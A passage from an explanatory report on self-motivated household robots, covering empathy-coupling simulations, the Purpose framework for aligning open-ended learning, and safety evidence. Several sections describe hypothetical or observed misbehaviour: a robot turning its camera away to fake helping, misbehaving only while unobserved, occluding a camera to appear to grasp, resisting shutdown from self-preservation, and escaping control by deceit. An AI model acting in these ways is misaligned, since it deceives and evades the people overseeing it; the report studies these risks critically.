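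In the second task, the agents were on a row of five squares, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. Energy was now continuous, with a set point of 0. Each agent lost 0.003 energy per step and gained 0.1 from food, and its drive was the square of its energy's distance from the set point. To help, the possessor had to fetch the food, carry it to the partner without eating it, and hand it over. Again, it learned to do this only when the partner's drive counted.

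Sharing food was not hard in this environment. An agent takes about ten steps to carry one item from the food to its partner and return for another, and each item covers an agent's losses for 33 steps.

In the third task, both agents could move freely in two dimensions and either could help the other. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move. Each agent also had a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that immobilised it at once, leaving about 300 steps before its energy reached −1 and the episode ended. Agents with affective empathy learned to bring food to a stranded partner, while those with no empathy or only cognitive empathy did not.

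### How strong the coupling has to be

Yoshida and Man used a coupling of 0.5 throughout and did not calculate how much coupling the possessor needs. The one-step calculation below, for the food-sharing task, is original to this report. It assumes that an agent that gets food is certain to have high energy at the next step.

They defined the drive in this task as the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, with desirabilities of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low:

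D(high) = −ln 0.95 = 0.05

D(low) = −ln 0.05 = 3.00

Suppose the possessor is high and the partner is low. If the possessor eats, it stays high, with a drive of 0.05, and the partner stays low at 3.00. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls to 0.05, but the possessor now risks losing energy. Its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.35. Passing therefore costs the possessor about 0.29 and saves the partner about 2.94. If w is the coupling, passing pays when

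w × 2.94 > 0.29

so w must be greater than 0.1. The same method gives the other cases.

| Possessor | Partner | Passing pays if the coupling is above |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.1 |
| High | High | 1 |
| Low | Low | 1 |
| Low | High | 10 |

With no coupling, eating is better in every row, which fits the first two conditions. At a coupling of 0.5, the possessor helps only when its partner is in need and the possessor itself is not.

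A possessor that can't observe its partner has to rely on the probability that the partner is low. At a coupling of 0.5, it should pass food whenever it is high itself and that probability exceeds about 11 per cent. The probability is 10 per cent two steps after the last food and 19 per cent after three, so the possessor would pass food every third step. This would explain the frequent, indiscriminate feeding in the affective condition, although a possessor that planned further ahead might pass food at different intervals.

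Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, used a small hand-built controller that does not learn and found a threshold in a similar task. The possessor started with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20, and the food was worth 0.25 to whichever got it. The possessor switched from eating the food to passing it at a coupling of about 0.91, close to the value of 1 in the table for two agents both in need.

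Sanyal also tested a corridor task, varying how much energy the agents needed to stay alive. When they needed little, a coupling of 0.25 was enough for the possessor to carry food to its partner. When they needed a medium or high amount, the possessor did not rescue its partner at any coupling he tried, up to 1. A motive to help therefore isn't enough if helping takes more time or energy than the agent has.

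### Where the concern came from

Substituting the coupled drive into the reward formula shows what the designers added:

reward = fall in D(self) + 0.5 × fall in D(partner)

The possessor's total reward is its own reward plus half of what the partner's would have been. Yoshida and Man built concern for the partner into the reward, and the possessor learned how to act on it, so the concern did not emerge from self-interest. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), they call the coupling a "hypothetical" term in the reward and conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond the agent's own homeostasis.

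The possessor's own needs do not seem to be required for it to pass the food. Without D(self) in the formula, it would have no reason to eat and would pass the food whenever its partner could benefit. In these tasks, the possessor's need for food competes with its concern for the partner.

Sanyal argues that coupling is more than a relabelled reward for helping. In his controller, the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal error before the agent plans, and the planner scores only the agent's own predicted state. When he removed the coupling, or fed it a wrong signal for the partner's energy, the helping stopped, although the planner and the available actions were unchanged. This is convincing evidence that the coupling produces the helping, but he still chose to include it and set its strength.

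The finding that observation alone does not produce helping is also less surprising than it sounds, because in the first two tasks the partner could never do anything for the possessor. Information about the partner's energy was therefore useless to a self-interested agent. Sanyal acknowledges that his own negative result follows from the design, since without coupling the information cannot affect his controller's choices.

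Self-interest can give a robot a reason to help someone it depends on. If the old man often lifts the robot onto its charging mat, a robot that understood the connection would want him to stay well enough to do it. Yoshida and Man's third task doesn't rule out this kind of helping, even though either agent could be the next to need rescuing. Accidents were rare, about one per agent every 2,000 steps, and a reward lost one per cent of its value with each step of delay, so the prospect of being repaid gave the agents almost no reason to help. Help that depends on self-interest would also last only as long as the man was useful to the robot, so it would end when he became too weak to lift it, which is when he would need help most.

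*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players do better by cooperating than by both defecting, but each scores more in any single round by defecting. Each agent predicted what the other would do and gave the other's outcomes a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0, good predictions did not produce cooperation. When both agents' weights were high enough, they cooperated over the long run. Albarracin and colleagues note that they set the weight themselves and that it did not arise from the agents' needs.

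*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that uses its own experience to imagine how its actions would affect others. A separate built-in incentive makes the agent avoid harm.

In Damasio's plan for vulnerable AI, as Crable reports it, designers define internal variables that represent the machine's "health" or "integrity". Undesired actions would upset the balance of these variables, and good ones would restore it. Someone would still have to decide which actions are undesired, so the plan is close to giving a schema network a negative goal for hurting people, with the penalty described as a loss of health.

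A supporter could reply that evolution built concern for others into people too, and nobody considers a mother's love fake because it did not come from her own hunger. This is a good argument that built-in concern can be real, but it does not support the claim that concern will grow by itself in a machine with needs. A designer who wants a caring robot has to build the concern in, and then faces the same questions that rules raise, such as whose welfare counts and how much.

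Built-in concern of this kind has some advantages over a rule. It covers any action that affects the partner's drive, including actions nobody thought of. It also gives the robot no reason to cause distress just to relieve it, whereas a fixed reward for each act of comfort might. With a coupling of 0.5, a robot that makes its partner worse off by 1 unit immediately loses 0.5 units of reward. If it undoes the harm a step later, it regains 0.5, which counts for slightly less because of the delay.

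### Learning to read a partner

In most of these experiments, the simulation gave the possessor the exact value of the partner's energy or drive. A real robot would have to infer the man's state from what it can see and hear, and having needs of its own might help it do that.

Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the agent's energy. Both agents had the same network. The possessor could observe its own energy and expression, so it could train a second network, a decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the partner's expression. Someone who knows how their own face feels when they are hungry might recognise hunger in another face in the same way.

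They tested this in the food-sharing task and on the row of squares, with 20 runs for each condition. The table shows the average episode length on the row of squares, with the 95 per cent confidence interval. Where there were two variants, it shows the one in which the possessor observed the decoded energy rather than the raw expression.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
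| Cognitive empathy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full empathy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that starts at the set point and never gets food lasts 333 steps, and with cognitive empathy alone the partner starved after about that long. With full empathy, training the decoder more than doubled episode length.

Surprisingly, an untrained decoder with random settings also kept the partner alive much longer than no coupling did. Yoshida and Man do not have a full explanation. A random decoder's output still varies with the partner's expression, so it may sometimes have rewarded feeding by luck. The wrong signal that ended the helping in Sanyal's tests did not have this advantage. A robot can apparently learn to help even when it reads its partner poorly. This is encouraging when food is all the partner could need, but less so when the wrong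 kind of help can hurt.

### Different bodies

The decoder works because both agents express the same energy level in the same way. Yoshida and Man state this assumption and compare it to the similarity between animals of one species. The old man and his robot lack that similarity, and nothing in the robot's own experience corresponds to nausea, breathlessness or grief. If the robot moves slowly when its battery is low, its decoder may classify his slow walk as a sign of low energy, and the robot will keep bringing him biscuits.

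Asada's robot would have the same problem with pain. A sensor that reacts to hammer blows could help it recognise that a blow hurts, but not that a man with arthritis is in pain when someone shakes his hand.

The decoder could be trained on people instead, and a vision-language model has already learned a lot about how people look when they are ill. This would probably work better, but the robot's own needs would no longer make their main contribution, because the robot would learn to read people from data about people and its concern for them would come from the coupling.

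A designer would also have to choose set points for the man. In the simulations, both agents have the same set point for energy, and more food is good for either of them until they reach it. If the robot's drive includes the man's blood pressure, his refusal to take his pills raises that drive and gives the robot a reason to press him even when he doesn't want them, but if it includes only his displayed distress, the robot has a reason to stop asking. The formula works with either choice, so the designer needs some other basis for making it.

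### Faking distress and looking away

People can also fake distress. A visiting child who learns that crying makes the robot fetch sweets will cry more often. The robot might then neglect the old man, who has been in pain all day and says nothing.

Albarracin and colleagues found that when one agent cared much more about the other's outcomes than the other cared about its own, the less caring agent systematically exploited it. A calculation with their payoffs shows why. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent puts weight λ on the other player's payoff and 1 − λ on its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better if λ is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating scores 5λ and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better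 if λ is above 0.2. An agent that weighs both players equally (λ = 0.5) will therefore keep cooperating with a player that always defects, and will earn nothing.

Letting the agents learn about each other during the game increased cooperation only modestly. A designer could make the robot's concern depend on how people treat it, which would discourage the child. But the robot would then also care less about a confused man who shouts at it, even though he may need its concern more than anyone.

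The robot can also cheat. Suppose it estimates the man's state from its camera and assumes he is well when it can't see him. With the figures from the food-sharing task, a man in need adds 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50 to the robot's drive. If the robot turns its camera away, this falls to 0.03 at once, and without any effort the robot earns the same reward as if it had helped him. This is Asada's missing step again, and the schema robot escaped its injury detector in the same way. Yoshida and Man's possessor couldn't do this, because the simulation always supplied the partner's state or expression.

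A designer could make the robot remember the man's last known condition and assume that it gets worse until the robot checks. Looking away would then raise the drive instead of lowering it. Drescher's infant could keep track of objects it no longer saw, so the memory is feasible, but someone would have to set how quickly the robot assumes the man's condition is getting worse.

### When the robot is in need as well

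The calculation for the food-sharing task also shows that, at a coupling of 0.5, an agent that has food and is low on energy eats it, even if its partner is low too. Similarly, in the old man's flat, a robot with a nearly empty battery would drive to its charging mat before taking him the phone.

A coupling above 1 would reverse this choice. It would also make the possessor pass food whenever its own energy was high, even to a partner who was already well fed, and a coupling above 10 would make it do so even while starving. In Sanyal's corridor, the helper's losses rose sharply at the highest coupling he tested. A robot that gives away all its energy soon can't help anyone, which is a practical reason to give it some self-regard. But a designer could meet much of that need with an emergency battery reserve, without making the robot value its own condition for its own sake. Self-preservation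 also gives a robot a reason to resist being switched off, and the coupling would outweigh that reason only if the robot thought that switching it off was good for the man.

Some people have other reasons to prefer a robot without needs. Chella reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. If Man and Damasio fully succeeded, a household robot might be distressed by a flat battery. Joanna Bryson, whom Chella also cites, accepts that we may be able to build machines that are moral agents or have moral claims on us, but considers building them neither necessary nor desirable.

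Some potential users have a similar preference. In the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven written answers, about 8 per cent of those analysed, asked for a robot that understands human states but has no feelings of its own. One person wanted robots to understand pain, how it shows and what it can lead to, but did not expect them to feel it. This sounds like what Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy, which rarely led the possessor of food to pass it in their study. But the respondents presumably also want the robot to act on what it understands. A designer could make it do so by including the user's needs in the robot's drive and leaving out the robot's own.

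## How can people guide a robot that sets its own goals?

A robot that counts the old man's needs among its own will still have hours when he needs nothing, and a curious robot will spend them exploring. It could make plenty of learning progress by finding out exactly how far each spoon slides across the table, though nobody needs that information. It could also do so by emptying his daughter's handbag, pushing a vase until it tips, or following the sound of running water into the bathroom while he is washing.

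In open-ended learning, a robot keeps acquiring new skills and goals without an assigned task. It may waste time on knowledge that its users can't use, and it may behave in ways they did not expect. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call this the autonomy-alignment problem in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. They want to keep the robot's curiosity, because robots in homes and hospitals will encounter things that their designers could not foresee. They want the robot to do what people ask, avoid what people forbid, and, within those limits, learn things that may turn out to be useful.

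The waste follows from how researchers often define success in open-ended learning. The robot first explores freely. Researchers then score it on its average performance across tasks it did not know about while exploring. Suppose a flat offers 1,000 learnable tasks, and the man would only ever ask for 20. A robot that has time to master 100, and does not know which ones matter, will master about 2 of the 20. If the test draws its tasks from all 1,000, emptying a handbag counts as much as laying the table.

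### Purposes, desires and goals

Baldassarre and colleagues' solution starts with a purpose, their term for what people want the robot to do, learn or avoid in any setting. For example, the purpose "sort the fruit into different containers" could mean putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate in one kitchen, and bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in another. The framework keeps the general purpose separate from its local versions, for both the person and the robot.

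| | The person | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | Purpose: sort the fruit | Desire: the robot's inner version of that purpose |
| Specific to one place | Apples in the pot, pears on the plate | The sensor readings that count as sorted fruit here |
| In the world | The states that satisfy the person | The states that satisfy the robot |

A need is a desire that the designer hardwires, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting pictures of fruit to train the robot's own vision. A mission is a desire that the robot learns. Sorting fruit would usually be a mission, since the designer doesn't know who will buy the robot. The designer can also hardwire a need to talk to people and find out what they want, so that the robot looks for missions.

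The mathematics describes how a mission should correspond to a purpose. A person who looks at a kitchen reduces the scene to the few features that matter, such as the kind of fruit and the container it is in. Each combination of features has a value for that person, which is positive if they want it, negative if they want to avoid it, and zero if they don't care. The purpose P consists of all the combinations with a value other than zero. The robot has its own features, and a function φ translates them into the person's. A combination m belongs to the robot's mission if

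φ(m) belongs to P

and its value to the robot is the value of φ(m) to the person.

A robot that had φ, which relates its features to the man's, would inherit his wishes exactly. But the robot cannot observe his mind directly, so it has to learn an approximation of φ. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore add a test based on states of the world. The robot is aligned with the man on some purpose if the same states satisfy both of them, given what each can observe.

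An invented example shows how a robot can pass this test with one set of fruit and fail it with another. The man shows the robot how to sort fruit using red apples and green pears. He sorts by kind, but the robot learns to sort by colour. While every apple is red and every pear is green, the two rules pick out the same states, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Then his daughter brings a green apple. The kitchen now holds a red apple, a green apple, a green pear and two containers.

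| Arrangement | Satisfies the man | Satisfies the robot |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | No | No |
| Pear on its own | Yes | No |
| Red apple on its own | No | Yes |
| Green apple on its own | No | No |

No arrangement of the fruit now satisfies both the robot and the man. If the robot finds the fruit correctly sorted, it will move the green apple in with the pear. This is harmless with fruit, but a robot that had learned to sort pills by colour would put two different white tablets in the same compartment.

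The robot can also have the right mission and still fail the test because of its senses. Under a yellow lamp, it may mistake a pear for an apple and accept an arrangement that the man would reject. An engineer would have to fix this failure in the robot's perception, whereas a wrong mission would have to be fixed in its motives.

How much the robot has to learn depends on what the man wants it to do. If he wants his fruit sorted, the robot needs only one reliable way of doing it. If he wants it to learn to handle fruit so that he can decide later how to use the skill, it should become competent with every kind. Suppose it can pick up apples and pears 90 per cent of the time, bananas 30 per cent and grapes 10 per cent. It scores 0.9 on the first measure, which counts its best result, and 0.55 on the second, which averages over all four. The second measure keeps learning open-ended but limits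 it to fruit, so the robot has a reason to practise on the grapes but not the spoons.

### An apple in the handbag

A purpose that directs a robot towards something doesn't restrict how the robot gets it. Narrowing the robot's curiosity to fruit would normally keep it away from the handbag, but if the daughter has packed an apple for the journey home, that purpose gives the robot a reason to search the bag.

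The framework represents prohibitions as desires with negative values. The designer can hardwire them as needs and rank them strictly above everything else, so that the robot considers its missions only after it has satisfied its safety needs. Suppose that going through a private bag has a value of −1. The unfamiliar apple in the bag is worth 1 to the robot's mission, and a familiar apple in the bowl is worth 0.5. If the robot added these values, with the mission counting three times as much as privacy, the bag would score −1 + 3 = 2 and the bowl 1.5, so it would open the bag. Under a strict order, the robot rules out the bag whatever the apple is worth and takes the one from the bowl.

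The strict order therefore avoids a problem in the schema network, where a large enough benefit could always outweigh the penalty for hurting people. But it shares the weakness that Salge and Polani saw in strict rankings. A robot that puts "break nothing" first would never drive past a vase unless the designer told it which small risks to ignore. The prohibitions also need to be ranked against each other, because a robot that must stay out of the bathroom should still go in when the man has fallen there.

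A prohibition stated in general terms can cover cases that a list would miss. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a purpose of not harming living beings could protect species the designer has never heard of. However, they leave a detailed treatment of ethics for later, and for simplicity they deal only with objectives that describe a state to reach, leaving out processes and states to maintain. Such objectives suit handling fruit better than protecting privacy, because a robot could take everything out of the handbag, look at it and put it all back, leaving the flat exactly as it was. To forbid this, the designer has to attach the negative value to the searching as it happens.

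The robot may also give itself desires that nobody intended. Baldassarre and colleagues allow it to create missions that serve its existing needs and missions, such as learning to open doors so it can get around the house. As with the schema robot, one of these missions could be to dodge the man's hand near the switch. A designer could guard against this by giving the robot a need to let people switch it off, and ranking that above its need to keep the battery charged. This works only if the robot recognises every way of obstructing the switch, including closing a door.

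### Weighing one desire against another

Below the prohibitions, the robot still has to choose among desires that it can't satisfy at the same time. Baldassarre and colleagues give each desire a priority and suggest several ways to use it. When desires are compatible, the robot can multiply the value of each by its priority and add up the results. When they are not, it can pick one at random, with the odds favouring those that score higher:

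probability of choosing desire i = e^(β × priority × value of i) / (sum of the same expression over all desires)

where a larger β makes the robot stick more closely to its top choice.

The random rule keeps a robot from neglecting its weaker desires forever, but it would handle prohibitions badly. Suppose β is 1, respecting privacy scores 10, and curiosity about the bag scores 5. The robot will follow its curiosity about once in 150 choices. If it passes a bag or a closed door a hundred times a day, it will pry roughly every day and a half.

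In a hypothetical scenario in the paper, a user adjusts a robot's priorities. The robot has a need to recharge, set at priority 2, and a mission to be near a smiling person during the day, set at priority 10. By day it keeps visiting people and risks running out of power. At night it goes to its charger, but on one trip it disturbs a sleeping person as it passes. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives a negative value to approaching people at night. After that, the robot visits people by day, leaves them alone at night, and charges when it has to.

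This kind of correction is attractive because the user can change one wish without changing what the robot has learned about doors, chargers or people. But it depends on numbers that ordinary users would find hard to judge. If a visit and an empty battery both have a value of 1, visiting scores 5 and charging scores 2 even after the correction, and the robot still runs flat. It charges in time only if an empty battery counts for more than 2.5 times as much as a visit. The user also made the correction only after the robot had disturbed someone. That is acceptable for noise at night, but a household shouldn't have to wait until someone touches the pills to rule that out.

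Baldassarre and colleagues advise changing a robot's priorities, but not its values, when it moves from one situation or user to another. Values rank the results within a single purpose, such as a fully sorted bowl above a half-sorted one, and changing them to make the whole purpose more or less urgent would distort that ranking. An earlier paper by Romero, Bellas and Duro, *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, addresses how to balance drives in robots that interact freely with people and other robots.

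The framework divides the problem into parts that still have to be solved. Someone has to match the robot's desires to people's purposes, settle conflicts between desires, and turn a general purpose into goals for a new place, and the robot then has to learn the skills. Turning purposes into local goals may be the hardest of these for a robot that has to respect privacy. "Stay out of private rooms" means the bedroom and the bathroom in the old man's flat. In his daughter's house it may mean a study whose door is always open, and in a hospital it means the space behind a curtain. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the robot could recognise the relevant objects, generate states that might satisfy the purpose, and choose among them by inference, simulation or planning. This is plausible for fruit and containers, which a camera can pick out, but it seems less plausible for private rooms,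 because what makes a room private is mostly an understanding between people.

### From the framework to robots

The European Union has funded a project to build such robots, called PILLAR-Robots. *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, CORDIS's progress report on the project for October 2023 to March 2025, describes the aim as robots that set their own goals from experience and still meet their users' needs. The target is level 5 on the EU's scale of technological maturity, which means that the technology works in a realistic setting outside the laboratory. According to the project description on CORDIS, the researchers want a robot's purposes to influence what it perceives as well as what it decides. For example, a robot whose purpose involves fruit would notice a fruit bowl before a handbag.

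PAL Robotics' *PILLAR-Robots* says the Spanish company supplies the wheeled robots TIAGo, which has one arm, and TIAGo++, which has two. The experiments test how the robots learn and make decisions by themselves in practical situations in food and agriculture, "edutainment", and industry and retail.

These are sensible places to start, because removing rotten fruit from a shop counter is a fairly clear purpose, and staff can say whether the robot has interpreted it correctly. A private home has vaguer purposes and more things the robot should leave alone. A trial that counted only how much fruit the robot sorted would miss half of the autonomy-alignment problem. It should also count the unwanted things the robot did while exploring, preferably with a robot driven only by curiosity in the same room for comparison.

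### Raising a robot like a child

Parents guide a child who sets their own goals, and they do it without writing down any function φ. Aaron Sloman made this comparison in his reply to McCauley on the University of Memphis page, but with a condition. He wrote that humans are among the things on earth most to be feared. We don't yet have ways to educate and socialise people so that we stop producing "human monsters, or monster cultures", but if we can find them, he argued, the same methods should apply to machines with humanlike intelligence.

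In this framework, besides hardwiring a desire, people can teach the robot a purpose by explaining it in words or by letting the robot infer it from examples of what satisfies them. Baldassarre and colleagues see difficulties with both ways of teaching. Words are ambiguous, and a person and a robot may link the same word to different things. Examples take up people's time, and a handful of them can fit many different purposes, as the red apples did.

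The number of rules that fit an example grows quickly with the number of details in it. Suppose the man shouts "No!" when the robot comes into his bedroom at night, through a closed door, while he is in bed. He might be objecting to the room, the hour, the closed door, his being in bed, or any combination of these, so the shout is consistent with 15 possible rules. The robot could find the right one by trying other cases, such as entering at noon while he is in bed, but it would break some of the rules in order to learn them. Asking him would be better. A well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out about half of the possibilities, so the robot would need up to four. That is acceptable for one rule, but the man may get tired of answering if the robot has ten rules to learn.

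Scolding can also teach a robot to misbehave only when no one is watching. Suppose a curious robot gets a reward of 0.3 for looking through the handbag and loses 1 each time the man says "No!" When he is awake in the room, he notices nine times out of ten, so the expected reward for opening the bag is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. When he is asleep, it is 0.3. The robot will leave the bag alone in front of him and open it while he naps, so anyone who watches it will think the scolding has worked.

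One remedy is to have the robot learn to predict people's judgements and use those predictions when nobody is there. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind tested such a method in 2017. They showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the robot received its reward from that network, so it could practise far more than anyone could watch. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

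A network trained on the old man's reactions might give the robot a bad mark for opening the bag during his nap. But in another of the OpenAI tests, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, because people judged it on video and this made it appear to be holding the object. The backflips show that feedback can teach a skill that is hard to describe but easy to recognise on video, whereas privacy and consent are often hard both to describe and to recognise on video.

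### Growing up in stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children first judge an act by whether it leads to punishment, later by what other people approve of and what the rules of their society require, and that some people eventually reason from general principles. The robot that waits for the nap is at the first stage. A robot that predicts, even while the man is asleep, that he would disapprove is closer to the second. A purpose that applies everywhere resembles the third. Not prying, for example, would cover letters and diaries as well as bags.

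Despite the resemblance, a robot won't necessarily move from one stage to the next by itself. The nap-time robot has no reason to, since its rule works well for it. Kohlberg's sequence describes children, and a designer who wants the same sequence in a robot has to supply whatever drives the progression.

Stages make more sense as a schedule for giving the robot freedom, as Kuipers suggested for power in general. Children have the least judgement when they are too weak to do much damage and an adult is usually within reach. A robot has its full strength from the first day unless the designer limits its speed and force. People could let it explore one room with someone present, then several rooms, and only later an empty flat, with a check before each step. The last step is the hardest to prepare for, because good behaviour around people is poor evidence of what the robot will do alone. The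 family would learn more by watching it through a hidden camera while the man naps than by supervising it for another month of afternoons.

Passing a stage doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay aligned. Baldassarre and colleagues warn, in their review of the wider research, that a system can start out aligned and drift away from its designers' objectives as it learns. They also mention attempts to build agents that don't learn to prevent people from interrupting them. A robot's upbringing would need something like this, because a parent can teach a child by stopping it in the middle of something, but a robot whose family keeps stopping it may mainly learn to avoid them.

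### What children bring with them

The analogy with children is weakest at the beginning, because evolution has prepared children to learn from more than a reprimand. A small girl who pulls the cat's tail hears her father say "No!", but she also hears the cat howl, which may upset her. She wants to please her father, and she copies how he strokes the cat, so she may learn not to hurt animals. A robot that receives only a penalty of 1 for pulling the tail may learn to avoid doing it only when someone is close enough to hear.

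A designer could try to give the robot similar dispositions, for example by coupling its drives to people's, as in Yoshida and Man's simulations. The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* explains why this may be difficult. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a machine with a hardwired module, the "intrinsic cost", that would determine its basic motives. The post argues that nobody knows how to write such a module and choose a training environment that together would give strong reason to expect a capable machine to care about people or let them control it. It also argues that following LeCun's outline would probably produce a machine that tries to escape control, including by deceit.

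That last prediction concerns machines far more capable than one that sorts fruit, so it may not apply to the old man's robot, but the first point does. Upbringing works on dispositions that are already there, so anyone who proposes to raise a robot has to say which dispositions it will start with and how the lessons will affect them. We don't need to understand a child's dispositions to raise one, but we know from long experience that children usually turn out tolerably well, and we have no such experience with any design of robot.

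A robot with excellent dispositions can still learn bad behavior from the people who teach it. A visiting grandson might praise it for frightening his sister. The old man might praise it for blocking the door when the nurse arrives, because he dislikes her injections, and the robot would have learned a mission that accurately represents his purpose. The strict order helps here, because a need that the designer hardwired, such as never shutting anyone in or out, would outrank anything the family teaches. But the designer would then be overruling the man in his own home, which he may resent.

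One person's wishes can also conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* asks how a computer could work out what we really want when we don't know it ourselves. The man may want privacy in the morning and company in the afternoon, and be cross with the robot both times. The column adds that an intelligent system should be able to recognize when changes in the world call for changes in its values and goals. It also questions whether we want machines that suppress their own goals and persuade us that they are doing what we want. Parents generally hope that a child will outgrow obedience and sometimes prove them wrong. A family that bought a robot to help an old man has less reason to hope for that, at least until someone can tell a robot that has found a better value from one that has learned to pursue its own goals while he naps.

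Engineers can copy a robot, an advantage that parents don't have. If one robot's upbringing goes well, ten thousand others can start from what it learned, and testers can put copies into situations that no one would inflict on a child. Copying would also spread bad lessons. If a robot learned in one flat that it may open any closed door, its copies would do the same in every other flat.

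## Is there evidence that self-motivated robots behave more safely?

Before a company puts copies of one well-raised robot in ten thousand flats, someone should check whether it treats people better than a robot that follows rules or was trained for set tasks. They could test both kinds of robot with the same body, in the same flat and for the same number of hours, and count the collisions, breakages and injuries.

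Published tests of whether self-motivated robots behave more safely are hard to find, and there may not be any. McCauley's claim of reduced risk was about his agent's own safety, and the experiments on empowerment and empathy measured options and food, not injuries. The closest evidence comes from robots that learned tasks people gave them.

### Collisions and broken plates

*OopsieVerse* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks the damage a robot does. In one test, researchers trained a robot to put a plate in its place. When they rewarded it only for getting the plate there, it succeeded but did much more damage than when they also penalized it for damage. With the penalty, it put the plate down gently.

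A robot can learn some caution without being penalised for collisions. *The One RING* (2024) describes a navigation system that learned to avoid obstacles because collisions wasted time. Adding a small collision penalty reduced the collision rate further, from 7.77 to 4.03 per cent, and raised the share of collision-free trips from 46.90 to 60.57 per cent, though about four trips in ten still included a collision.

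*SLAC* (2025) studies a robot that is closer to being self-motivated. The robot first explores in simulation with no task, to learn movements it can use later. The researchers warn that exploration alone gives the robot no sense of safety and could irreversibly damage real hardware. They therefore added penalties for large movements, sudden changes in movement, collisions and excessive force, and found that the same penalties worked in all their environments and tasks.

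In these studies, much of the care came from a reward term concerning harm. None of the studies tested whether it matters who chose the robot's goals. A curious robot without such a term may well be less safe than the robot with the plate, because a broken plate is new and surprising, and the robot could make steady progress in learning how crockery breaks.

A filter outside the learning system can have a larger effect than a penalty. In preliminary tests reported in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024), a trained robot arm collided in 32 to 100 per cent of runs without a filter, depending on difficulty, and in none with a filter. These tasks differed from the navigation trips, so the figures are not directly comparable.

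### Why a robot that tries everything comes to grief

A robot that learns from experience has to try actions before it knows their consequences, which can be dangerous. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes away this danger by supposing that the learner can get back to any situation from any other, and so can recover from every mistake. That assumption fails in a flat with stairs, where a robot may not be able to recover from a fall.

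Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about what happens without this assumption. It applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment they will eventually act as well as any agent could from their current position.

To meet the guarantee, the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has driven off the top stair ten times and decides never to do it again. There is a possible world that matches everything the robot has seen so far, but where an eleventh drop brings the highest possible reward forever. In that world, a robot that stopped after ten drops would never get this reward, which would break the guarantee. It therefore has to try an eleventh time, and by the same reasoning a twelfth.

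If every drop has at least a probability ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n drops is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 37 per cent after 1,000 drops and 0.7 per cent after 5,000, and it approaches zero as the drops continue. The robot can avoid destruction only if destruction stops being within its reach, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The proof also assumes that the robot cannot secure almost perfect rewards forever, since it could then stop exploring.

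The theorem covers any event that can be defined by the robot's actions, perceptions and rewards. If "the robot injures the man" is such an event, a robot with this guarantee will eventually injure him or become unable to. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average.

None of the robots in the earlier experiments has such a guarantee. Ernest settled into a cycle and usually missed the best one, and a robot that seeks learning progress gives up on things it can't learn. The theorem doesn't apply to these robots because they leave some things unlearned, which is often sensible. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent choosing between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. One early try of the second action is worth 0.59,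 so the agent makes it. After a failed try at step 100, the agent assigns a 99 per cent probability to the second action never giving a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

A household robot won't run forever, so the theorem doesn't predict what it will do in its first year. But it does show that a designer can't promise both that the robot will eventually find the best way to do everything and that it will stay out of trouble. A more ordinary danger is that even a robot without that goal can break a vase by pushing it off a shelf once.

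### Safer ways of exploring

The exception in the theorem suggests one remedy, which is to make the worst events impossible from the start. Cohen and colleagues point out that being unable to destroy itself would seriously limit a very advanced agent, but a stair gate barely limits a robot that is learning to lay a table. Weak motors help in the same way, but they don't prevent the robot from giving the man the wrong pills, which takes very little strength.

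In simulation, as in *SLAC*, a robot can break things without causing real damage. But it can only learn about dangers that the programmers put into the simulation. For example, it may learn how hard it can grip a cup without breaking it, but still hurt a man with arthritis when it takes his hand.

Among the existing proposals that Cohen and colleagues list is one in which a robot restricts itself to actions that it can probably undo. The robot could roll a ball across the floor but not push the vase. It would need to know beforehand which actions it can undo, and a robot that has never seen anything break has no experience from which to learn this.

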